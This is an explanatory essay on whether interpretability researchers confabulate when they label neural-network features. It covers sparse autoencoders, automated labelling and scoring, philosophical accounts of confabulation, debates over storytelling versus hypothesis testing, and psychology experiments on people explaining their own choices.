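# Do researchers confabulate when they explain what neural network features mean?

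## How features get their labels, and what would count as confabulation

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a text or a photograph, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Its numerical settings come from training on data, not from a programmer, so the quantities it computes along the way have no names. Researchers name a quantity afterwards by looking at the inputs that make it large and noticing what those inputs have in common. They may conclude that it stands for legal clauses, for example, or references to the 1980s.

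But people find themes easily, and a description of this kind can be sincere and fluent but still wrong. Psychologists and neurologists use the term "confabulation" for a related failing in people's accounts of themselves. Whether interpretability researchers confabulate depends partly on how their descriptions are produced and partly on how broadly the term is defined.

### Neurons, features and attributions

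Most of this work concerns language models, which read text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of the model holds a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one position in the list that a layer computes midway through its feed-forward part, which follows the exchange of information between tokens. The neuron fires on an input when the number at its position is positive.

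A single neuron is often hard to label because it fires on several kinds of input that have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network meant to undo the mixing. It learns from the activations of the first network, which stays frozen. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it takes a vector of activations h with D entries and computes a much longer code z with K entries, z = f(W_e h + b_e). It then computes an approximation of h from z, ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d). Training sets the weights W and biases b so that ĥ is close to h while most entries of z are zero. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of W_d is the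 feature's direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction when active. A typical SAE has tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which a few dozen are active at any token.

This training optimizes the autoencoder only for accuracy and sparsity, not for meaning. Researchers hope that sparse features will match human concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, lists the weakness of sparsity as a proxy for interpretability among the method's open problems.

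Attribution methods start from an output and score each part of the input for how much it contributed. Some compute how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part, while others mask or delete parts and measure how the output changes. Researchers can draw the scores over a photograph as a heat map, also called a saliency map. The map marks places in one picture but doesn't show what about those places mattered, so someone still has to interpret it. An analyst who sees a bright patch over a dog's ears and writes that the network recognises dogs by their ears is claiming more than the map shows.

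### From activations to a sentence

Researchers label features in much the same way everywhere. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source version of the procedure in detail. The team first ran the model under study over 10 million tokens of web text, in blocks of 256, and recorded where each feature fired. In one dictionary of 131,000 features, an average of 30% per layer fired no more than 200 times in the whole sample, and 15% never fired.

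For each remaining feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, put delimiters around the active tokens and listed how strongly each one activated the feature. They then asked a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to describe concisely what the excerpts had in common. An example in the instructions pairs excerpts containing "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" with the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Generating a million labels this way costs about $200.

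A feature's label can depend heavily on which excerpts the labeller sees, even when each possible label reads like a finding. Labellers usually see the top-activating examples, the excerpts on which the feature is most active. For one feature, these led the model to write about buffers, things that separate or shield one thing from another. Excerpts from the whole range of activation added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which suggested that the feature responded at least partly to spelling. For another feature, the wider sample was less helpful. The top examples gave a clear label about food and leftovers, while the wider sample gave a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and possession.

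The instructions matter too. Those used by Paulo and colleagues require a final interpretation, forbid a list of possible ones, and provide no way to report that there is no pattern. Allowing a model to decline may not change much. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models could answer "no clear concept", but they still named a concept for between 84% and 100% of features, depending on the type of autoencoder. Those features may have deserved their names, but when nearly every feature gets a label, having one is little evidence that a feature represents a clear concept.

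Researchers wrote feature labels by hand before language models could, and they still do for small, closely studied parts of a network. Of the 16 description methods that Feldhus and Kopf tabulate, 14 use a language model to write the descriptions. The two with human authors both describe circuits, which are groups of components that work together on one task. Most methods use language models because there are so many features to label. *DECODE* (2026) reports that a typical autoencoder has 16,384 to 262,144 features and calls manual inspection infeasible. Crowd workers and other annotators now mostly rate whether a label fits the excerpts beside it, though some studies have them write reference labels to compare with the machine's.

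Paulo and colleagues found that labels from their language models scored about as well as labels from a human, so the switch from human to model labelers may matter less than it seems. The model works from the same evidence the researcher used, and the researcher still decides which excerpts it sees and which of its labels to build on.

### Detection and fuzzing scores

Many labels are never tested. When they are, the test usually treats the label as a prediction about which texts will activate the feature. In a test called detection, a judge, normally another language model, reads the label and a handful of unmarked excerpts, then says whether each one activates the feature. In another, called fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the label.

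Paulo and colleagues give their judge an example with a label about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the detection version, the correct answer is yes for an excerpt about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and one about tackles and guards, and no for an excerpt about a defensive end and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The different answers for the defensive end and for the tackles and guards show that even a specific label leaves borderline cases unclear. In the fuzzing version, the Gronkowski excerpt is correct because "tight end" is marked, and an excerpt about line coaches is incorrect because "about" and "men" are marked.

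The arithmetic is simple. Paulo and colleagues score each feature on 100 activating excerpts, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 non-activating ones. The score is often balanced accuracy, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes as the average of two rates:

BA = ½ × [P(yes | feature active) + P(no | feature inactive)]

A judge who says yes to 80 of the 100 activating excerpts and to 10 of the 100 others scores ½ × (0.8 + 0.9) = 0.85. A judge who says yes to everything scores 0.5. Labels assigned at random had a median score of 0.51 on both tests, about what chance would give. In an older method, simulation, the judge predicts how active the feature is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predictions and the true values.

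Detection and fuzzing can give the same label different scores. In a study by Paulo and colleagues, a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The judge could tell that a marked "is" fitted the description, but such verbs are common in English prose, so the label did not pick out the sentences in which this feature fired. Human ratings of 81 labels on a four-point scale had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the fuzzing scores and 0.59 with the detection scores.

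The inactive excerpts are a more serious weakness. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of text, so a random inactive excerpt will usually differ from the activating ones in almost every respect, and an overly broad label passes as easily as an exact one. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random excerpts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in a particular context or to that word anywhere. Near-miss negatives address this problem. These are inputs that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature if the label is right. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to 50 per feature, taken from texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the one under test. It also has two language models each write labels and test the other's. This is stricter than the method in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse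 Autoencoders* (2026), where a single model writes the descriptions and then validates them.

### What confabulation is

German neurologists of the early 1900s used the word "confabulation" for the false memories of amnesic patients. In *Introduction*, a survey of the concept, Hirstein gives the example of a former office worker who is asked what he did yesterday. He says he was doing the year-end inventory, although he retired 20 years ago. He is not lying, because he believes what he says. One researcher calls this "honest lying".

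A true claim can also be a confabulation. If an amnesic patient names the wrong weekday four times and then happens to name the right one, Hirstein would still count the fifth answer as confabulation, because his definition depends on the claim's grounds rather than its truth. He holds that a person confabulates when they make a claim, believe it and are confident of it, but the thought behind it is ill-grounded and they do not know this but should.

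In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) applies the idea to healthy people explaining their choices, and uses two imaginary shoppers to distinguish confabulation from honest error. Each takes the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and explains that it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so her only mistake is about the stockings. Roberto chose it because of its position but doesn't know that, so he confabulates when he gives brightness as a plausible reason.

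The definition of confabulation needs some adjustment, because interpretability researchers are explaining a network rather than themselves. A researcher who labels a feature after reading forty excerpts has some evidence, so it would be odd to call the label ungrounded. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) raises a similar difficulty about memory, where a confabulation can be well justified and a genuine memory badly justified. Bernecker distinguishes the two by their causes. A genuine memory depends on the past representation it reports, so a different past would have left a different memory, and a confabulation lacks that dependence.

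In this sense, a label is a confabulation when someone gives it sincerely and fluently without access to the real cause, and would have given it even if the cause had been different. Different excerpts produce different labels, but a label can depend on the excerpts without depending on what the network has learned. If a network with random weights would also have produced excerpts with a common theme, and the labeller would have presented that theme as the network's concept, then the label is a confabulation, however closely it fits the excerpts.

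A hypothesis may be no better supported than a confabulation when someone first proposes it, but its author holds it tentatively and has some idea of what result would disprove it. Sharkey and colleagues want every description of a component treated as a hypothesis until tests have supported it, and they write that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in their field. A fair guess in a laboratory notebook can therefore become a confabulation if it is presented as a finding in a paper's abstract before it has been tested.

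"Confabulation" also has another meaning in current interpretability research. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) study tools that turn a single vector of activations directly into prose, without using excerpts. They call a claim in that prose confabulated if the text the model was reading contradicts it or does not support it. By this measure, more than 75% of the claims from four released tools were confabulated. Yet a judge who saw only the prose could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Prose this useful must depend heavily on the activations, even with its false details, so a high rate of confabulation in this sense does not establish confabulation in Bernecker's sense.

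### The acceptance-rate criterion

A single label does not reveal whether its author would have written it anyway. Over many labels the question becomes one of counting. Take some stories known to be true and some known to be false, put them before whoever decides which stories to believe, and compare how often each kind gets accepted. Call the two rates t and f. If p is the share of stories that were true to begin with, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an accepted story is true:

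P(true | accepted) = p·t / [p·t + (1 − p)·f]

Suppose 30% of labels are true (p = 0.3) and researchers accept 90% of the true ones (t = 0.9). The table shows the results for two values of f.

| | Before judgement | Accepted if f = 0.8 | Accepted if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| False labels | 70 | 56 | 7 |
| Share true | 0.30 | 27/83 ≈ 0.33 | 27/34 ≈ 0.79 |

In the first case, acceptance raises the probability that a label is true by only about three points, because the researchers accept most true labels but accept false ones nearly as often. Even if they accepted every true label, the probability would rise only to 0.35. To reach a probability of 0.9 from the same starting point with t at 0.9, they would have to reduce f to about 0.04.

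Fluency is therefore weak evidence that a label is true. Researchers accept labels that read well, so if false labels also read well, f is close to t. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives some reason to worry about this, because it reports that several standard methods can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. If f equals t, acceptance gives no information about whether a label is true. An essay on the website Read the Sequences makes the point informally, saying that someone who is equally good at explaining any outcome has zero knowledge.

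The starting value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and people may disagree considerably about the right value. Someone who thinks that 90% of labels are true will be 91% confident in an accepted label when f is 0.8, but acceptance adds only one percentage point to that confidence.

Measuring f requires labels that are known to be false, and the result depends on how those labels are produced. Swapping labels between features is easy, but the false labels are often easy to spot, as when a label about football is attached to a feature for web links. A false label written to fit the excerpts being shown is harder to detect and more relevant. One way to obtain such labels is to write them for a null network, which is known to lack what the researcher is looking for. The test must also specify what the label claims. "This feature is active on idioms" may be true of a network in which "the model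 uses this feature to recognise idioms" is false, so testing the first claim does not give an acceptance rate for the second.

The same comparison applies to automated scores. Under Chen's rule, a score counts as evidence for a label only if the judge beats every rule that ignores the label, on the same items, and if shuffling the labels lowers the score to the level of those rules or below. The fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, fail the first condition. Most of their activating excerpts are centred on the strongest token, and in Chen's reconstruction of the marks, a rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. The models do not seem to have used this rule, since they seldom followed it on the few items where it gave the wrong answer.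 Even so, the score alone cannot show that a label is true, because a rule that ignores the label can beat it.

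## Three views of what researchers do when they name a feature

Interpretability researchers largely agree that a label can sound plausible, score well and still be wrong. They disagree about why this happens, and therefore about how to fix it. One view is that many labels are stories that nobody has tested. Another is that a label is a hypothesis, which good researchers then test. A third is that the researcher's habits matter less than the evidence, which often fits several explanations equally well. The views overlap, and some papers defend two of them, but they lead to different expectations about how people and labels will perform in experiments.

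### Labels as untested stories

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition. Researchers look at a heatmap, or at the photographs that excite a neuron, and feel that they understand the network. They often assume, without checking, that the method shows something real about the network and that the examples they see are typical.

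They illustrate the danger with the bell curve. In one dimension most of its mass lies near the centre, but in a thousand dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell at a fixed distance from the centre, like a soap bubble. People naturally expect the mass to stay near the centre. Neural networks also have thousands of dimensions, and an intuition that fails there feels the same as one that holds.

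Vivid images add to the problem because they give a strong sense of understanding whether or not they are faithful. Someone who judges visualizations by eye may choose the samples that best show a pattern, perhaps without meaning to. Leavitt and Morcos also compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people reveal their own preoccupations by describing inkblots. They are in effect claiming that the acceptance rate f is high, meaning that researchers believe a false label with a good picture about as readily as a true one.

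Leavitt and Morcos's first case is saliency maps. Many of these maps follow the edges in a photograph, and people also notice edges, so the maps look sensible to them whatever the network has learned. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that the methods gave researchers "the answer we wanted to hear", whether or not it was true. This is close to confabulation as defined above, except that the theme comes from the method and the researcher only puts it into words.

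The other case is the naming of single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from Huszár (2017) of a hypothetical neuron that responds to static, the random speckle of an untuned television. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input may return a plain grey square, and someone who saw only the square would misname the neuron. In a real case, also from 2017, Radford and colleagues reported a neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text. Donnelly and Roegiest later removed it, and the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. The label may accurately describe when the neuron fires, but the idea that the network depended on it was wrong.

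In a separate experiment, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to some classes of input more than others. Researchers had been naming neurons for this property, but the networks could largely do without it, and some performed better with less of it. However, they also cite a study of language tasks in which removing neurons selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones.

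Saphra (2023), in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, objects instead to studying a network only after training. She compares the resulting explanations to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots", in which people explain a trait's purpose without knowing how it arose. Europeans once thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was welcoming an honoured guest. They had watched the behaviour closely, but they could not tell that the bird was being tricked until they considered how the cuckoo had evolved.

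A trained network may contain features left over from earlier in training, just as people have tailbones. Language models at first behave much like tables of short word sequences and later learn more of the structure of language. A feature that helped the early model may survive in the finished one without doing anything useful. Other features may be side effects of training that never had a use. A researcher who inspects only the finished model could find a clear theme in such a feature's top-activating examples and credit the feature with a job it doesn't do.

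Saphra's main example is about grammar. Words that are close together on a sentence's syntax tree tend to have similar representations inside a language model, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the model groups words grammatically. But words that are close on the tree also tend to occur together, as "football" and "match" do more often than "football" and "uncle", so a model that tracked only co-occurrence might show the same pattern. For some models, Saphra thinks evidence from training supports the grammatical explanation. These models learn local relations first, and they learn longer ones more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases.

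She admits that she has published analyses of finished models herself, and describes a recent project that nearly relied on them alone. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers repeatedly from different random starting points and found that the results fell into clusters that generalized differently. They suspected that each training run had become trapped in its own region. But the finished models would also have formed clusters if some runs were just slower than others. So the team examined checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Models near the middle of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supported the original idea. Some other models, however, moved to the better cluster.

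Leavitt and Morcos call intuition indispensable as a first step, but they ask researchers to "question their 'wow'" and to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels. Saphra accepts that a finished model can support simple claims, such as that a neuron activates when some property is present. Many feature labels claim only that, so her criticism applies mainly when someone also says what the feature is for.

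Similar complaints still appear. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, lists distinguishing real computations from "artifacts of human-imposed narratives" as one of the field's key challenges. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that papers often present carefully selected examples, or capabilities on which the method happens to do well. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns about "minimal circuit stories", which credit a whole task to a handful of components and can mislead when nobody has done the key checks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when a researcher claims a feature fires on noun-adjective sequences, a sceptical reader cannot tell from the claim whether the researcher has found a mechanism or "fit a story to noise".

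These critics have done this kind of work themselves, which gives their judgement some weight. Still, two case studies and a series of complaints can show that researchers make this mistake, but not how often.

### Labels as hypotheses under test

Defenders of feature labelling can accept much of this and reply that it describes unfinished work. Sharkey and colleagues divide the study of a network into three steps. Researchers break the network into components, describe what each component does, and then check the descriptions. A label belongs to the middle step, so it is expected to be a guess. In the last step, researchers test whether the label predicts the network's behaviour, for instance on new inputs, in unusual failures or after someone has altered a component. Sharkey and colleagues explain that researchers often skip this step because it takes a great deal of time and mental effort.

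*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is an early example of the full procedure. The team studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Researchers at the time disagreed about whether its neurons stood for anything a person could name. The team picked out a family of neurons in an early layer that seemed to respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to curves at a different angle. They gave seven arguments that these neurons were curve detectors.

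Four of the arguments concern what makes the neurons fire. When a program adjusts an image to excite a neuron as much as possible, the image turns into a curve. Photographs that strongly excite a neuron contain curves at the expected angle, and those that moderately excite it tend to contain flatter or tilted curves. Artificial drawings of curves also excite the neurons, while straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. If someone gradually rotates a photograph, one neuron stops firing as the next in the family starts.

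The remaining arguments come from the network's wiring. The weights leading into a curve detector show a plausible method for detecting curves, which is to add up evidence from simpler detectors for short pieces of curve at each point along the arc. The neurons that receive its output respond to circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. The team also set all the weights of a replacement by hand, using only their understanding of the method, and it behaved much like the original.

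Different arguments rule out different mistakes. Many of the photographs that activate one of the neurons most strongly show clocks, so someone who relied on top-activating examples might call it a clock detector. But the neuron also fires at a bare arc on a blank background, which a clock detector wouldn't be expected to do. The handmade replacement is especially hard to explain as storytelling, because weights based on a fluent but wrong description of the mechanism probably wouldn't have worked.

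*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up by Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), breaks "this neuron detects curves" into several claims that could fail separately. The neuron must respond to curves themselves, not to something that accompanies them. It must respond to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour or texture, and have no important second function. Together, the neurons must also cover curves at every angle.

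To test one neuron, Cammarata drew more than 800 images at random from every level of activation and sorted them by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. He used four groups: curves at the angle the neuron responds to most, imperfect versions of such curves, curves at a clearly different angle, and images with no curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. Weighted by activation strength, the first two groups accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity.

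Many images excited the neuron even though Cammarata had seen no suitable curve in them. When the team visualized which earlier neurons had contributed, they found faint curves in many of these images and concluded that the neuron had detected curves Cammarata had missed. They may have been right, since Cammarata had found that after looking at hundreds of curves he could no longer tell subtle ones from afterimages. But the team resolved the disagreements in favour of their own label for the neuron, and they relied on visualizations, the kind of evidence that Leavitt and Morcos distrust most.

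The artificial drawings leave less room for interpretation. Some simple curves raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average. The team also tested a rival label, that the neuron responds to any shape at the right angle, using drawings of corners as near-miss negatives. The neuron responded somewhat when one arm of the corner lined up with its preferred curve, and most strongly when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. The response grew as the team rounded the corner off. Only the curve label predicts this ordering.

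Even in this case, Olah and colleagues say that their arguments do not exclude a rare second kind of image that also excites the neurons. Curves are also unusually convenient to study, because a computer can draw them in endless variations and the detectors sit only a few layers from the input. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly for these reasons, but the study still took months instead of the planned week. In the next layer, they found a neuron that looked like a curve detector with some confusing extra behaviour, until they noticed that it was responding to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle. They treat the choice between "curve" and "tilted circle" as a judgement call, and accept that interpretation can be subjective in such cases.

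Two findings from the same project also count against the storytelling charge. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues reported that it responds to several unrelated things, though they could have proposed a shared theme, such as shiny rounded surfaces. They also describe neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which probably help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background. These neurons confused the team at first, so the label can hardly have come from what they expected to see.

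Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues give a similar example from language models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches particular answers. They graph the features that influenced one another on the way to an answer, then test the graph as a hypothesis by suppressing or amplifying some of those features in the real model. They fix their labels and groupings before measuring the results, so they cannot adjust a label to fit the outcome.

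Given one prompt, the model wrote a rhyming couplet that ended in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. But features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Altering these features changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. In this case, the researchers started with an explanation and gave it up because of the evidence.

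Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are selective. Their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. They found planned words in only about half the poems. Some of their checks could not have failed, because their interventions guarantee that certain effects will match the graph. They therefore put most weight on changes in the model's final output.

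Some researchers on this side doubt that more measurement is the answer. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that a young field often lacks numbers it can trust. A researcher can measure the wrong thing with great precision. Their own team once got promising summary statistics for a new way of training feature dictionaries, and discovered that the statistics were misleading only by looking at the features themselves.

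They propose the "signal of structure" as a guide for such work. This is a pattern too complex and detailed to come from chance or from the instrument. Robert Hooke's discovery of cells through a microscope in the 17th century would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens. They find the weights between curve detectors convincing for the same reason. They are not convinced by some saliency maps, because the striking structure in them may come from the photograph rather than the network.

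This is a reasonable defence of looking, but it gives little reason to trust the labels researchers choose. Olah and Jermyn grant that people could argue over how to interpret the curve detectors' weights, and insist only that something is there. A researcher can be right that a network contains real structure and still confabulate when explaining what that structure means. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

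More recent papers propose stricter standards. One item on a checklist in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) is whether a paper's claims are falsifiable. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say a claim should be falsifiable, meaning a targeted test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on unfamiliar inputs; and predictive, meaning researchers can use it to predict how the network will behave in conditions they have not tried.

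They then rate four families of methods:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models must reach their decisions through concepts chosen by human experts. Attention methods measure how heavily a model weights each token when it processes another, and probing trains a small classifier to read some property from the activations. None of the four meets all three requirements. Lee and colleagues think that causal and mechanistic work comes closer than heatmaps to what Leavitt and Morcos wanted, because researchers doing it more often state hypotheses that a test could refute. However, they say the field has only partly achieved the careful practice that would answer the charge of storytelling.

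### Labels that the evidence cannot settle

Lee and colleagues also give an example in which careful testing might not help. Suppose that in the available text every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that fires on these people could stand for "doctor" or "male", and no test on similar text can distinguish the two, so a sincere and cautious researcher who chooses "doctor" may still be wrong.

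*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this kind of ambiguity, known as non-identifiability, is the main source of the field's trouble. It distinguishes four ways an interpretation can fail: the estimate may be noisy, no explanation of the permitted kind may fit, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researcher may have measured one thing and made a claim about another. The last is partly human error, but even a perfectly disciplined analyst could run into the other three.

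The paper's remedy starts from a pragmatic idea of what an explanation is. A label or a circuit diagram is a simplified model that stands in for the network, and researchers should judge it by how well it lets them predict and control the network. To do so they must say which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will count errors. The score of an explanation e is then its average error:

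L(e) = average over q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

Here q is a question from the chosen set and D is the penalty for a mismatch. Suppose someone tests a label on 100 questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. Eighty of them ask whether the feature will fire on a given text, and the label gets 72 right. The other 20 ask what the model will write if someone removes the feature, and the label gets 5 right. The label's error is 0.23 overall, 0.10 on the first kind of question and 0.75 on the second. Whether it is a good label depends on whether the researcher wants to predict when the feature fires or what happens when it is removed.

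*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore denies that a neural network has a single correct explanation. But once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted form and the penalty, which explanation does best is an objective matter. Whether the researcher made the label up then matters less, because an explanation is judged by how well it predicts, not by whether it came from a guess or a careful reading of the examples.

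Some researchers will find this unsatisfying, because they think a network runs one particular algorithm and they want to know which. The paper argues that they need evidence that singles out that algorithm, so they face the problem of ambiguity too. It also argues that engineers who care only whether an explanation is useful need to compare their results with a suitable control, because otherwise a method can appear useful on a benchmark and still find patterns where there are none.

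This scheme still leaves room for the analyst's preferences. The paper concedes that a researcher could choose the questions and the permitted explanations so that a favourite explanation wins. It asks only that researchers report these choices, so that readers can recognize them as assumptions. But a researcher who has built in a preference without realizing it may not know there is anything to report.

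Other papers apply similar reasoning to the language of individual claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) gives "Is this the honesty feature?" as an example of a question with no definite target. It asks researchers to state which quantity they mean, which changes to the network they are considering, and which set of explanations the evidence leaves open. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that common validation scores leave important assumptions untested. In one popular method, a program searches for a match between a proposed algorithm and the network's activations, and a high score may mean only that the search was good at finding matches. The paper also responds to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. It says that researchers who avoid causal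 language need not meet its requirements, but that they also claim less.

Neuroscientists have met the same difficulty with living brains, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the singing worsens but later recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that the region feeds, so it doesn't isolate what the region itself does. A researcher who ran only the first experiment would have made a falsifiable prediction and seen it succeed, but might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the region's role.

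Hu and colleagues also apply the lesson to the choice of what to label. Early neuroscientists explained object recognition by single cells that responded to faces or other complex things, but later researchers found much of the information spread across populations of cells. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still tell what task an animal is doing from neural activity after they exclude every individually selective neuron. Anyone who labels a feature assumes that features are the right units, and Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat that assumption as a hypothesis too.

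### Where the views disagree

The storytelling charge depends first on whether researchers notice when they are inventing an explanation. Leavitt and Morcos write of cherry-picking that may be unintentional and of inkblots that reinforce a researcher's biases, which suggests that researchers often don't notice. If they did, it might be enough to ask them to be careful. Whether they notice matters less if they rely on tests, because a test can refute a label even when its author is sure of it. But someone has to doubt the label enough to test it, and an author who is sure of it may not.

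A false label for a feature does little harm if colleagues and reviewers catch it, but they may believe it as easily as its author did.

The views also differ on what is to blame when a method produces a convincing theme from a network that has learned nothing. Leavitt and Morcos would blame the researcher for believing the theme without checking it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* would blame the analysis, which would mislead anybody because it lacks a proper comparison. Those who see labels as hypotheses can agree with both, provided that comparison with such a network exposes the bad labels.

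It is harder to say whether the evidence can single out one explanation. If a few well-chosen experiments usually rule out the rivals, as the drawings of corners did for the curve detectors, ambiguity is a reason to test more thoroughly. But if many incompatible explanations survive even thorough testing, a label that passes every test can still be just one of several that would pass. A pragmatist could still use that label, but someone who had said it was what the network "really" represents would have claimed too much.

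The most direct evidence comes from testing labels on new data. If most labels correctly predict when their features fire and what happens when someone changes those features, the charge that researchers are just telling stories is much weaker, even if they came up with the labels casually. Both kinds of prediction matter. The sentiment neuron, for example, tracked sentiment well enough to justify its name, but removing it had little effect on the network.

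## Do people invent reasons for their own choices?

Psychologists have tested whether people can invent an explanation without noticing, mainly by asking them to explain their own choices. An experimenter can arrange the situation and so know more about what caused a choice than the person who made it. People might be expected to explain their own choices better than an analyst explains a network, since the decisions took place in their own heads. If they still invent reasons, analysts probably could too.

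### Split-brain patients

Some patients with severe epilepsy have had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech. Each half controls the opposite hand and receives what appears on the opposite side while the patient looks straight ahead. An experimenter can therefore show a picture to the right half without it reaching the half that controls speech.

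The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known case in the 1970s. They showed a chicken's claw to a young man's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. He explained without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. This is confabulation in the strict sense, because he would probably have given the same reason for the shovel if his right hemisphere had seen a vegetable garden.

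Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere works as an "interpreter" that builds plausible stories about why a person acted. Whether this happens in the left hemisphere is open to doubt. *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection* (Vogel, 2024), a doctoral thesis from Lund University, describes a study that scanned the brains of 57 healthy people while they silently explained their choices, some of which the experimenters had swapped. Explaining a choice they had not made was associated with extra activity on the right side only, including in areas that people use to make sense of others. Few people have had the operation, so Gazzaniga's patients cannot show whether people with intact brains also invent reasons for what they do.

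### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes real counterparts to Bortolotti's two imaginary shoppers. In two studies, passers-by judged the quality of clothes laid out in a row, supposedly for a consumer survey. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose items on the right, and preferred the rightmost stockings to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nisbett and Wilson found this by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence the choices with smells.

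Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons. When they asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost everyone denied it, and many looked worried that they had misunderstood the question or that the interviewer was mad.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when someone later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the cue doubled the frequency of the intended answer, from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. When the experimenters asked about the pairs specifically, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. These reports showed little insight, because for some answers many more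 students reported an influence than the pairs could have influenced.

Nisbett and Wilson think that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a choice of that kind, not by looking back at how they decided. They make this judgment using theories that they mostly share with others in their culture. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may simply be applying a general theory of why people enjoy parties, after quickly checking that no one he strongly disliked was there. Such answers are often right because the shared theories are often right, but they go wrong when the real cause is one that nobody would think of, such as the position of a pair of stockings on a table.

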